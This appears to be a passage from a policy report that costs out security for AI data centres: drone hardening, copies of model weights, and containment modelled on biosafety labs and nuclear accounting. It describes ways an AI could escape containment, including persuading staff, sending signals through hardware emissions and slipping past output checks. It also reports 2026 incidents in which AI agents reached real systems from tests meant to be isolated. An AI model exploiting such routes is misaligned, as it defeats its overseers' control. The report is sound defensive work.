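CNews' *Гигантский российский страховщик потребовал от ЦОД устойчивости к атакам БПЛА* (2026) quotes a Russian insurer's July 2026 tender for a data centre that can withstand a drone weighing up to 350 kg, flying at up to 350 kilometres an hour and carrying the equivalent of 80 kg of TNT. The drone must not break through, bring down supporting structures or open the sealed rooms. Air and exhaust shafts must have bends so that neither a drone nor fragments can fly straight in. Cable-and-mesh screens on steel frames must cover the generators and cooling units, to catch the drone and set off its warhead at a distance. The insurer wanted space for only 20 racks, with 30 more in reserve. The tender gives no price because the insurer was still asking suppliers for information.

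For the same blast pressure on the roof, the gap between screen and roof must grow with the cube root of the charge's mass. Suppose a screen 5 metres above the roof makes a 2 kg charge harmless. An 80 kg charge would require a gap of 17 metres. A 500 kg missile warhead would require 31 metres, and no mesh would catch the missile. The tender's drone has about 1.7 megajoules of kinetic energy at top speed. A one-tonne missile arriving at 1,500 metres a second has about 1,100 megajoules, more than 600 times as much, not counting the energy of its warhead.

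Public contracts for drone detection and interception at data centres are hard to find. The closest official budget is the $250 million that FEMA gave to the US capital region and the 11 states hosting football World Cup matches in 2026, an average of about $21 million each. That money covers stadiums and whole cities, so a single data hall should need less.

The estimates below therefore use assumed prices. Radar and cameras cost $2 million, last five years and need one permanent operator, paid as a security guard. A mesh screen over the hall and the 50-metre equipment yard around it covers 90,000 square metres and costs $300 a square metre. Half a metre of extra concrete over the hall costs $1,000 a square metre, including stronger columns.

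| Measure | Yearly cost, example hall | Small drone | Large attack drone | Ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight restriction | Application only | Deters careless pilots | No effect | No effect |
| Detection | $0.8 million | Warns guards | Gives seconds of warning | Needs military radar |
| Two-person police team | $1.0 million plus equipment | Can stop many | Can stop few | No effect |
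| Mesh screen | $3.5 million | Stops most | May set it off early | No effect |
| Concrete roof | $5.2 million | Stops it | Helps if a screen is above it | Unlikely to stop a direct hit |

The equipment and construction in the table cost $69 million, nearly 6 per cent of the $1.2 billion for building, land and utility works. A Russian investor quoted in SIA.ru's *ЦОДы защитят от дронов* expects shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections to add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of a site, or $60 million to $120 million for the example hall. The $69 million falls within that range, but both estimates are rough, and the Russian one triples if the cost of a site includes its servers.

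A concrete roof should be part of the first design. Half a metre of concrete weighs about 1.2 tonnes per square metre, or 48,000 tonnes over the whole hall, far more than an ordinary roof can carry. A screen is easier to add later and protects the cooling units, which a concrete roof over the servers leaves exposed.

Even a small, unarmed drone is a threat at an SL5 site because it can land an eavesdropper's radio receiver on the roof. Moving the receiver from a kilometre away to within 10 metres makes the signal 40 dB stronger. A screen keeps the drone only a few metres further away, which hardly weakens the signal, so the site still needs full shielding and guards who check the roof.

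Only a state can defend against ballistic missiles, because a private company cannot lawfully operate the military radar and interceptors needed. An interceptor for the US Patriot system costs roughly $4 million in Army budgets, while DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) puts a Shahed attack drone at $30,000. Firing one interceptor still makes sense if it saves more than about 0.1 per cent of the value of a $3.8 billion hall. The difficulty is the number of drones, since an attacker can buy about 133 for the price of one interceptor. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the Emirates during the war, and some reached data centres despite the country's air defences.

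### Copies in other places

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist quoted by Jones, argues that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. The strikes on the Emirates support his argument, because the data Amazon could not recover there was data customers had kept in a single zone.

Copies of data have to be far enough apart. Amazon's zones within a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, and the strikes in Bahrain damaged several, so keeping a copy in a second zone did not guarantee its safety. Yandex's three sites were in different Russian regions, but drones reached them all within days. A source quoted in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* said Yandex could cope with losing one data centre, but losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. Moving copies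 abroad would help, but data laws often forbid it. The United Arab Emirates relaxed its data laws for some organisations after the strikes.

Secret model weights are a harder case because every copy is also something to steal. If each site has a yearly chance d of destruction and t of theft, and the sites are independent, then for n sites

chance of losing every copy = d^n

chance that a thief gets at least one = 1 − (1 − t)^n

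The next table assumes 2 per cent for both d and t. These are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

| Sites with a copy | Every copy destroyed | At least one copy stolen | Theft risk allowed per site to keep the total at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 3.96% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 5.88% | 0.67% |

A second copy removes nearly all the risk of destruction but almost doubles the risk of theft. A third adds as much theft risk as the second and reduces the risk of destruction very little. It is even harder to justify if one enemy might attack every site in the same week. If such campaigns account for a tenth of the 2 per cent risk, two sites reduce the chance of total loss to 0.23 per cent, and a third reduces it only to 0.20 per cent.

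The price of another copy depends on how it will be used. A copy that is only stored needs just a small vault. A shielded room of 1,000 square feet at the Army's 2012 price costs $0.93 million, or $121,000 a year. If the drives stay in locked containers, the 15-minute alarm limit applies, and a quarter share of a two-person guard team adds $245,000 a year. If the vault had its own guard team, it would cost $1.1 million a year in total.

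A copy that has to run needs a full Red Zone. The developer could split its 100 MW between smaller halls, each with its own guards and perimeter. Two halls of half the size need only 4 per cent more metal for shielding than one large hall, because most of the metal is in the floor and roof. Alternatively, the developer could build another complete hall. That hall would do useful work, so only the cost of securing it counts here, which is about $20 million a year if secure construction adds 10 per cent to the building cost.

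| Total sites | Extra yearly cost: vaults | Same computing, split between halls | Extra full halls, security only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none |
| 2 | $0.4–1.1 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $0.7–2.2 million | $8 million | $40 million |

Splitting the halls looks cheap in the table, but training one model across distant sites is slower and depends on the long-distance links that Thiergart and colleagues are not sure they can protect. A vault seems the better choice for a developer that mainly wants the model to survive.

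Encryption makes the vault safer because a stolen drive is useless without its key. The developer can split the key among three places so that any two parts can rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing. A running copy of the model needs a site as well protected as the original, since the model has to be decrypted to work, but an encrypted copy in storage does not. The developer still has to guard the parts of the key and test occasionally that it can restore the model.

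It also has to make the copy before an attack. Amazon's customers could move surviving data out over the network quickly, but the Weight Enclave's limit on outgoing data could make that take months. Staff carrying drives out of a burning hall would be working among firefighters and broken walls, when a thief has the best chance of stealing one. With a copy already in the vault, guards can concentrate on keeping people away from the wreckage.

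Stored copies don't protect the $2.6 billion of servers, so they can only partly replace hardening. Suppose a strike destroys a quarter of the hall's $3.8 billion value and stops the rest for six months. The loss is about $1.34 billion, of which $390 million is lost computing. Hardening that costs $120 million, or $15.6 million a year, pays for itself if it would prevent such a strike and the yearly probability of one is at least 1.2 per cent. If the hardening works only half the time, the break-even probability is 2.3 per cent. Strikes hit three of Yandex's five large data centres in a single week, so hardening would easily have been worth its price there if it had worked. For a hall in the middle of the United States in peacetime, the yearly risk of an air attack is probably well below 1 per cent, and a vault copy and a design that leaves room for screens are a better use of the money.

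## What biological and nuclear facilities teach about containing AI systems

Containment means keeping an AI system from acting on or communicating with the outside world except through approved channels, whereas screens, hardened roofs and spare copies protect an AI site from outside attackers. AI developers have little experience with containment, but biologists who study lethal viruses and engineers who handle plutonium have decades of it. Government auditors have published reports on some of the biologists' failures.

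### How a maximum-containment laboratory works

The United States sorts microbiology laboratories into four biosafety levels. The highest, BSL-4, is for agents such as Ebola virus that often kill and are hard to treat.

Fans keep the air pressure inside a BSL-4 laboratory lower than outside, so air leaks in through any small gap. The speed of the leak is roughly

speed = √(2 × pressure difference / air density)

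If the air pressure in the room is 25 pascals lower than outside, a difference of about one four-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, air flows in through a crack at up to 6.5 metres a second, so a small crack does little harm while the fans run. A radio shield has no such protection, because a signal can leave through a gap as easily as it can enter.

The exhaust air goes through two high-efficiency filters in series. A typical filter stops at least 99.97 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch, so if the filters fail independently, two let through at most 0.0003², or about one particle in 11 million. If both have the same faulty seal, the second adds much less protection. In the SL5 draft, the two encryption devices on long-distance links come from different suppliers to reduce the risk of a shared fault.

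Workers wear sealed suits with their own air supply. On the way out they stand in a chemical shower that disinfects the suit, then take it off and wash. Solid waste leaves through an autoclave, a steam steriliser with a door on each side, and the outer door stays locked until the cycle finishes. Liquid waste drains to tanks where heat or chemicals kill anything alive. The walls, floor and ceiling are sealed so that staff can fill the empty room with disinfecting gas before repairs.

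### Tests, shutdowns and leaks

A laboratory has to show that these systems work before it handles dangerous agents, and keep showing it afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates such laboratories in the US, sets out yearly checks in its *Biosafety Level 4 (BSL‑4)/Animal BSL‑4 (ABSL‑4) Laboratory Facility Verification Requirements*. For example, staff must test the chemical showers and their alarms, and use biological indicators, typically strips of hardy bacterial spores, to confirm that room decontamination leaves no spores alive. The programme's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety* also covers reversals of air pressure and whether staff have verified the ventilation again after major changes, such as replacing a fan.

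Laboratories usually do much of this work during a planned shutdown, which can last weeks. Leaving the example hall idle for two weeks would cost about $30 million. An AI site should therefore design its containment so that engineers can test most of it while the servers run, and test the rest when the hall is already shut down for new hardware.

Two incidents show how containment can fail away from the laboratory bench. GAO's *Assessment of the Nation's Need Is Missing* describes a power failure at a laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. No agent escaped, but the incident showed how hard containment is to maintain. At Pirbright in the United Kingdom, a leaking pipe did let live virus out, and vehicles splashed with contaminated mud carried it off the site, according to Relias Media's *Is it safe?*

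Backups, error logs and discarded drives are an AI site's equivalents of the Pirbright pipe, because they can carry protected data out of the most secure area without passing the main checkpoint. The Atlanta failure suggests that sites should also check what each control does when it loses power. A device that limits outgoing data should block all traffic when it fails, even though this stops work. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether encryption devices that fail in this way need backup units.

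Outside checks on these laboratories have been weak. GAO found that there were no national standards for designing, building, commissioning and operating them, and that not all laboratories followed the existing guidance. Oversight also relied partly on laboratories to monitor themselves and report their own incidents. A private Red Zone would have the same weakness because its owner accredits it.

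### What the Kansas laboratory cost

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, is the best-documented recent example of the cost of containment. The Department of Homeland Security built it to study dangerous animal diseases, including in large livestock, and transferred it to the Department of Agriculture (USDA) in February 2024. GAO's *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* put the expected construction cost at about $1.25 billion. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the project was supposed to open in 2018 and had already exceeded its first budget by hundreds of millions of dollars.

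Building Design+Construction's *U.S. Department of Agriculture opens nation's first biosafety level 4 containment facility* gives the floor area as 707,000 square feet, so the average price is about $1,770 a square foot. The BSL-4 rooms must have cost more per square foot, because much of the building has lower containment and 87,000 square feet is a utility plant. As with bunkers, the price per square foot is little help in estimating what containment would add to the cost of an AI hall.

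Despite its cost, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility does not yet have a working BSL-4 laboratory. In *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design*, published in July 2026, USDA's Office of Inspector General concluded that Homeland Security had not configured or commissioned the building properly for high-level work with animals. USDA had accepted it without a complete commissioning report, and KSAL's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational* puts the cost of the resulting fixes at $75.8 million. USDA hopes to finish key repairs in 2027, four years after the building opened, according to the Farms.com article *Agricultural Biodefense Infrastructure Faces Delays in High-Risk Pathogen Research* (2026). Lower-risk research has continued in the meantime.

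The fixes come to 6 per cent of the construction cost. The same share of the example hall's $1.2 billion would be $73 million, or $9.5 million a year at 13 per cent. A developer can reduce this risk by making both its acceptance of the building and the builder's final payment depend on passing the shielding, alarm and isolation tests.

The public audits deal mainly with construction and readiness, so they are a poor guide to yearly running costs. GAO does distinguish the operations and maintenance staff that USDA expected to need from its scientists. Every 100 operations and maintenance staff cost about $10 million a year at an assumed $100,000 each, before energy, filters and chemicals. The construction cost alone is $163 million a year when annualised at 13 per cent, although a government can borrow more cheaply than that.

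### Early proposals for containing AI

Computer scientists discussed containing AI long before AI models could break into computer systems. Roman Yampolskiy described what he called the AI confinement problem in a 2012 paper. He classified ways of communicating with a confined system by how much information they let through, and proposed limiting people to asking "safe questions" and removing hidden messages from the answers.

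In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) later tried to make the idea practical and described three grades of containment. Light containment uses ordinary tools such as firewalls and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones). Medium containment adds modest cost, for example through specialised hardware or outside supervisors whom the developer tests with drills. Heavy containment is for systems far more intelligent than people, and might mean letting the system give only a few yes-or-no answers or putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach.

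According to the paper, competing developers would probably not accept heavy containment, but responsible ones might accept measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude. Every physical measure priced so far easily meets that test. The main drawback of heavy containment would be lost usefulness, since a developer cannot do much research with a system that can only answer yes or no.

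Babcock and colleagues also explained that an air gap is not enough, because it can keep a system off the internet but does not stop the system from tampering with its tests, monitoring or hardware. They were also worried about software barriers, because someone had discovered a critical flaw within the previous two years in every major product of this kind that they examined. They therefore recommended layering different kinds of barrier and adding tripwires that shut the system down if it does something suspicious. They warned that developers might switch off a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms. False alarms also lead guards to ignore metal detectors.

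The next table matches biological and nuclear practices to measures at the example site. All the quantities and prices are assumptions.

| Practice | AI equivalent | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward airflow | One-way links for incoming data | 10 links at $100,000 each, lasting five years | $0.26 million |
| Exit decontamination | People read text before it leaves | 1 megabyte a day | $0.61 million |
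| Waste treatment | Destroying old drives on site | 1,000 drives at $500 each | $0.50 million |
| Nuclear material accounting | Inventory of model copies and keys | Two full-time staff | $0.54 million |
| Nuclear reliability checks | Repeated screening of staff | 100 people, 12 hours and $2,000 in fees each | $0.38 million |
| Commissioning tests | Isolation check before each risky test | 200 tests, two engineers for four hours | $0.24 million |
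| Planned shutdown | Hall idle for inspection | One day | $2.2 million |

The total is about $4.7 million, less than 0.6 per cent of the hall's yearly cost. Cost is a less serious problem than effectiveness, because some of these measures work less well on an AI system than on a virus or plutonium.

### One-way links and useful output

A data diode is the closest thing a network has to inward airflow. It has a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side, and a fibre between them. The receiving side has no light source, so it cannot send anything back, including error reports or requests for missing data. The sender therefore has to add redundant data or send everything more than once.

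A diode pointing inwards lets a developer load new data and software without giving the model a route out, but it does not stop an attacker from hiding something harmful in the incoming data. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want all external data held in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing anything it flags. They accept that current screening cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

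OPSWAT, which sells data diodes, says they eliminate attacks that depend on a return path. This is fair for the link itself, but a diode does not block a return path through a forgotten second cable.

The comparison with biology becomes weaker when a facility has to release useful output. A BSL-4 laboratory can email its results anywhere, because a virus cannot travel down a cable. An AI system's useful answers and its harmful messages are both data, and they leave by the same route. If a developer adds an outward diode beside the inward one, the system can communicate in both directions again. The pair still helps, because each direction can have its own checks, but a person or a program has to decide what may leave.

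People can inspect only a small amount of data. Someone who reads 250 words a minute covers about 90 kilobytes an hour, so reading one megabyte takes 11 hours and costs about $1,700 at $150 an hour. A Weight Enclave with the illustrative limit of one megabit a second could transfer 10.8 gigabytes a day. Reading all of that would take 120,000 hours, or 15,000 people working eight hours each. The limit slows the theft of weights, but it is thousands of times too high for people to inspect everything.

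Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave could release a model's answer without its intermediate reasoning, combine many results into a summary, or release a plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside to carry it out. These steps make the output easier to inspect. They also help the data limit, which works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

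Even a few kilobytes of code can do harm if they contain a deliberate flaw that a reader misses, and no wall, filter or data limit will detect the flaw. The developer has to run the code somewhere isolated first, as the SL5 draft requires for experiments that AI models write.

### Counting copies

Nuclear plants keep accounts of their material much as a bank keeps accounts of cash. At regular intervals, staff measure what is there and calculate

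material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a nuclear plant's records show much more material than its measurements find, the gap may be due to theft, but it may also be due to measurement error or material stuck in a pipe. A plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent cannot rule out a loss of 10 kg, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as enough for a possible bomb. Large plants therefore need guards, seals and cameras as well as material accounting.

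Plutonium accounts can reveal a theft because whoever takes the metal leaves less of it behind. Copying a model leaves the original file in place, so an inventory can miss the theft even though a computer can count files without error. If a developer begins and ends the month with five copies and a thief has made a sixth, the formula still gives zero.

An AI site therefore has to track the movement of weights as well as the copies it holds, by recording each time anyone reads them and how much data crosses the site's boundary. If outgoing data is limited to one megabit a second, a 1 per cent error in the count could hide 108 megabytes a day, and stealing one terabyte at that rate would take about 25 years. A thief who disguised weights as approved output would evade the count but would still be held to one megabit a second.

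The inventory is still worth keeping because forgotten copies are easier to steal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes an attacker might use. Such copies accumulate quickly because developers save a model's state during training so that they can resume after a fault. Saving it every hour for 90 days creates 2,160 copies. If the developer encrypts each copy, it can concentrate on guarding the keys and can make a copy useless by destroying its key. The SL5 draft also calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on weights, at least one of them with the highest clearance.

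Outsiders may want to verify what an AI site is doing without seeing its confidential data. *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes that devices on the network produce signed digital fingerprints of the site's activity. The operator keeps the underlying records, and an inspector can later demand a random sample to test against the fingerprints in a secure setting. If an operator falsified 1 per cent of the records, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99^300). If it falsified one record in a million, the chance would be 0.03 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at detecting a large, unreported training run than the theft of a single copy of a model.

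Accounting does not work for research secrets, because people carry them in their heads. These secrets are also valuable. RAND reports that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who obtained two years of secret improvements would need one-eighth as much computing to reach the same performance.

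### Staff whom the system can influence

Nuclear organisations also check repeatedly whether their staff are still reliable. Under the US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, staff in the most sensitive jobs have medical, psychological, management and security reviews every year, as well as random drug and alcohol tests. Supervisors can temporarily remove someone from sensitive work because of illness or stress. The reviews may reveal that someone is in financial trouble before a foreign agent tries to recruit them.

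It is unclear how well such programmes work. US biology laboratories introduced similar ones after 2001, but GAO found in 2009 that nobody had evaluated their cost, effectiveness or impact. An AI developer that copies them would be spending the $0.38 million in the table on a plausible but unproven precaution, and should keep records to judge the results.

Laboratories also require long supervised training. At one US government laboratory in Maryland, new staff must complete at least 40 supervised visits and 100 hours in the BSL-4 area before they can work there alone. If an AI site required the same of each new escort, with a trainer present throughout, it would cost about $20,000 per escort, assuming $100 an hour each for the escort and the trainer.

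An AI system, unlike a virus, can talk to the people who study it. Reliability checks are meant to identify people who are disloyal, impaired or open to blackmail, and they may miss an honest employee whom a model has persuaded that helping it is right. Babcock and colleagues cite informal role-playing experiments, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing it, as a sign that containing people's behaviour is difficult. The experiments are a reason to plan for the risk, but they involved few participants and no actual AI, so they can't measure how large it is.

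Two-person rules help less than they seem to if both people have read the same persuasive argument. If a model had an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading each person, it would persuade both only 1 per cent of the time. But if the same argument works on similar people, the real figure could be close to 10 per cent. The second approver should therefore have no contact with the model and should judge the request against written rules. Training should also cover cleaners, electricians and others who work near the machines, who may not realise that plugging in a cable could break the isolation.

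### The isolation failures of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic's models and an OpenAI agent each reached real systems from a security test that was supposed to be isolated. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* describes the causes. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with the outside evaluator. OpenAI assumed that the software barrier around its test would hold, but an AI agent found a previously unknown flaw in it.

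Like Anthropic, OpenAI had relaxed its model's safeguards for the test, and both companies' models were trying to complete their assigned tasks. Security executives told Axios that the test environments were at fault and that the models had not rebelled. Some of these executives run companies that sell security products, but their explanation fits the facts. It also makes the incidents more relevant to containment, because a model can get out through a route people left open even if escape is not its goal.

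The next table compares how measures in this report would probably have affected the two failures.

| Measure | Misunderstanding about internet access (Anthropic) | Unknown flaw in the barrier (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| No physical connection to the outside | Prevents it | Keeps the agent on the local network |
| Inward one-way link only | Prevents it | Keeps the agent on the local network |
| Isolation check before the test | Should find the connection | Probably misses the flaw |
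| Limit on outgoing data, set to protect weights | Little effect | Little effect |
| Phone bans, guards, shielding, distance, hardened roofs | No effect | No effect |

The data limit would have done little because a stolen password or a small program takes less than a second to cross a one-megabit link. Most of the expensive construction would have been irrelevant. An air gap would have worked, but Anthropic's failure happened in another firm's test environment, so isolating Anthropic's own hall would have made no difference. Anthropic would have had to run the evaluator's test at an isolated site, or inspect the evaluator's site as carefully as its own.

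A useful isolation check tests the actual connections, because the paperwork may be wrong. Before the test starts, engineers trace every cable, confirm that wireless hardware is absent, and try to contact a harmless outside address that the developer controls. A separate monitor on the outside line confirms that nothing arrives. The developer and the evaluator each sign a list of permitted connections, which should expose any misunderstanding. Any change to the equipment invalidates the result, just as replacing a laboratory's fan requires a new ventilation test. The SL5 draft includes tests of whether data can get out, but leaves their frequency to the developer.

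At an assumed $1,200 per check, this is one of the cheapest measures in the report. It cannot rule out unknown routes, so the riskiest tests still need a physically separate network.

The incidents also help show which defences against hostile states would work against misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The air gap, the data limit and the ban on unapproved code are useful against both, while door searches, bunkers and setbacks do almost nothing against a misaligned model. Shielding is useful against both if a model could signal through its hardware's emissions. The SL5 draft leaves out measures specific to misaligned AI, so a developer that builds to it would still have to design its own rules for inspecting output and protecting staff from manipulation.

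### RAND's secure inference data centre

One way to avoid forgotten connections is to build a site with very few. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference (running a trained model). The design divides the system into strictly separated parts that exchange data through diodes. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components meet their specifications and do nothing else. Such proofs are practical only for simple components, so the design omits every feature the site doesn't need.

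In their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps that an AI data centre performs, and cut the unnecessary ones. This led them to a design with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, tightly restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

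Fixed software gives an attacker, or the model, fewer chances to introduce new code. But engineers cannot quickly repair a flaw they discover later, and they must repeat much of the approval process to move to a newer model. The design is also unsuitable for training, which needs constant changes to code and data.

Keeping people out also costs money, because broken equipment goes unrepaired. A 1 MW pilot site with 10 racks like the example hall's would have 180 server trays. It would cost $8.5 million a year at the hall's rates, though a small site would probably cost more per megawatt. With no repairs, up to 27 per cent of the trays would be out of service after a year, and the lost computing would be worth about $1.1 million. If technicians came every three months in a planned shutdown, the loss would fall to about $0.3 million. Each visit would involve about 12 repairs, and four visits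 would cost roughly $24,000 in labour, far less than the $0.8 million they would save.

RAND says developers could build these sites now with proven technology, and recommends moving on to detailed design and prototypes. It accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make the sites unsuitable for general use, and suggests using them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response seems the hardest of these to support, because Comer and Young assume that the service can be intermittent and delayed. That would suit planning for a disaster much better than responding to one.

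## Whole-site security budgets, delay and who pays

The cost estimates so far cover one measure at a time, so they could easily leave something out. Total security spending at comparable sites provides a check, although none of those sites does quite the same job as an AI developer's.

### What comparable sites spend

NNSA, the agency that runs the US nuclear-weapons sites, pays for physical security out of the same budget as the weapons work. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the agency's security programme employs more than 2,200 officers to protect over 6,000 buildings and about 60,000 people. At the police pay assumed earlier for armed guards, about $101,000 each with benefits, these officers would cost about $222 million a year, or 1.1 per cent of the $20.4 billion that Congress provided for weapons activities in fiscal 2026. The full security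 cost is higher, because the programme also buys counter-drone equipment and is replacing an ageing electronic security system.

The share is low mainly because the rest of the budget pays for making and maintaining warheads, so staff numbers are a better basis for comparison. The weapons sites have one officer for every 27 people. At that ratio, the example site would need 22 guards for its 500 office staff and perhaps 100 people in the hall, close to the 20 estimated earlier. The guards' duties would differ, though, because officers at weapons sites have to keep armed attackers away from material that could make a bomb, while an AI developer mainly has to prevent copying, which an employee can do without breaking in.

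At US commercial nuclear plants, physical security accounts for about 10 per cent of operating and maintenance costs, according to Idaho National Laboratory. A large part of this pays for the on-site guard forces that plants have had to maintain since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The laboratory's research web page, *Physical Security*, puts security at about 7 per cent of the total cost of generating power, with labour making up half. The two percentages are compatible if operations and maintenance account for roughly 70 per cent of the total generating cost.

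American Action Forum, a US policy group, cites an estimate of 9,000 guards at 61 nuclear plants, or about 148 per plant. It calculates that the 5,190 guards employed directly by the industry together earn $272.2 million a year. If contract guards earn the same, pay for all 9,000 comes to $472 million, or $7.7 million per plant, before benefits and equipment. The wage figures are undated and probably several years old.

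The choice of percentage makes a large difference to an AI site's security budget. Ten per cent of the example hall's $90 million running costs is $9 million a year, while 7 per cent of its $850 million total cost is $60 million. The lower figure is the better guide to guarding costs, because chips make up most of the total and a hall doesn't need more guards when chip prices rise. Even a force of 148 guards at police pay would cost only $15 million a year. Nuclear plants need forces of this size because they must be able to repel a trained paramilitary group, and a successful attack could release radiation.

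The US National Security Agency's data centre in Utah is closer to an AI site in function. GlobeSt (2010) reported a $1.2 billion contract for 100,000 square feet of data-centre floor and 900,000 square feet of support and office space. The contract included a large SCIF, a vehicle inspection building, a visitor control centre and perimeter security, but the article doesn't price them separately. If the SCIF covered only the data-centre floor, its extra cost in the Army's model would be $68 million. Fences, barriers and gates like those for the example hall's 100-metre setback would add about $6 million, bringing the total to 6 per cent of the contract.

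Route Fifty's *$1B NSA 'spy' center underway in Utah* (2011) reports that the contract price excludes hardware and that the site needs 65 MW of power. WYSU (2013), a public radio station, reported upkeep of $20 million a year and a staff of about 100 technicians. The NSA's analysts work elsewhere and reach the data over a network, much as an AI developer's researchers may work far from the chips. But the Utah centre is on a military base and has no public customers, whereas an AI developer has to vet its own staff and may need to sell access to its models.

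| Comparable site | Security cost | Share | Equivalent for the example site, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear-weapons sites, guards only | $222 million a year (estimate) | 1.1% of weapons budget | $2.2 million for 22 guards |
| Commercial nuclear plant | $7.7 million a year in guard pay | About 10% of running costs for all security | $9 million |
| NSA Utah centre, SCIF and perimeter only | $74 million once (estimate) | 6% of construction contract | $9.6 million |

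The earlier estimates for the example site add up to a higher figure. Securing the office costs $8.9 million a year, time at the door $3.5 million, cleared repair technicians $1.4 million, extra guards $1 million, a 100-metre setback $1.9 million and containment $4.7 million, for a total of about $21 million. Securing the hall adds $16 million a year if it raises the price of the building works by 10 per cent, or $38 million using the Army model's rough figure. The whole site would then cost an extra $37 million to $59 million a year, or 4 to 7 per cent of the hall's yearly cost. Each of the comparable sites covers only some of these items, so their lower figures are not surprising. The sum leaves out bunkers, drone defences and any loss of productivity among researchers.

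### The cost of opening late

Security can also cost money by delaying a site's opening. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the source of the earlier Carnegie Endowment figure, models a 100 MW US data centre, the same size as the example hall. It estimates that opening a year late would cost $543 million, more than 5 per cent of the data centre's roughly $10 billion life-cycle value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, at $441 million.

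Life-cycle value is what the site's future income, minus its costs, is worth today. The model assumes 12 years of operation followed by a sale, with new chips every four years. It values an hour of a new Nvidia GB200 chip at $10, assumes the chips are in use 70 per cent of the time, and discounts future money at about 6 per cent a year after inflation.

At full capacity the data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay might seem to cost over $2 billion. The loss is much smaller because the income arrives later instead of disappearing, and the developer can also postpone buying the chips. If a delay of t years moves all income and spending back by the same amount,

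loss = V × (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^t)

where V is the life-cycle value and r is the discount rate. With V at $10 billion and r at 6 per cent, a one-year delay costs $566 million, close to the model's $543 million.

| Delay | In proportion to the one-year loss | Simple discounting | Carnegie model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $45 million | $48 million | not given |
| 3 months | $136 million | $145 million | $178 million |
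| 6 months | $272 million | $287 million | $353 million |
| 1 year | $543 million | $566 million | $543 million |
| 18 months | $815 million | $837 million | $877 million |

In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs about 30 per cent more than a quarter of the one-year loss, and a six-month delay costs about 30 per cent more than half of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that the model discounts cash flows in whole years. One more month of delay can push the chip purchase into the next year, so billions of dollars of spending are discounted by another year, which offsets part of the loss.

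Real delays may not be proportional either. If the chips arrive on schedule but the building is late, the example hall's servers cost $52 million a month while they sit in a warehouse. A lender may also renegotiate or withdraw a loan. A developer that uses the chips to improve its own models could lose customers to a rival with a better model, a loss that calculations based on chip rental prices leave out. The authors call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is confidential and income is harder to estimate than costs.

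Delay can cost more than the security measure that causes it. A 10 per cent increase in the price of the hall's building works is $120 million, less than the loss from opening three months late. A hall that had to wait 12 to 18 months for government accreditation, as SCIFs typically do, would lose $543 million to $877 million. An outside inspector who could approve a private Red Zone within a few weeks would therefore be worth paying for.

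Security work causes no delay if it finishes before the site has electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US data centre takes 18 months to start operating if it generates its own power at first, and 30 months if it waits for a grid connection. Shielding that takes 24 months to install would delay a data centre with its own generators by six months, but would not delay one that is waiting for the grid. A new bunker that takes three years to build would delay both.

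### Building early or retrofitting

Developers can meet the SL5 Task Force's six-month activation target only if they prepare their sites in advance. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) based partly on input from 21 experts, argues that building in security from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than retrofitting, and is sometimes the only option.

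How much a developer should build early depends on how likely it is to need SL5. Suppose that full protection of the example hall costs $120 million if builders include it from the start. A retrofit costs the same for construction but closes the hall for six months, which adds $390 million. The developer could also prepare the hall by spending $40 million on the floor shield, wall plates and space for filters. If it later needed SL5, it would spend another $90 million on the remaining parts and lose $65 million from a one-month closure. If p is the probability of needing SL5, the expected costs are

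- full protection at the start: $120 million
- preparation: $40 million + p × $155 million
- retrofit: p × $510 million

| Probability of needing SL5 | Full protection at the start | Preparation | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 million | $48 million | $26 million |
| 25% | $120 million | $79 million | $128 million |
| 60% | $120 million | $133 million | $306 million |

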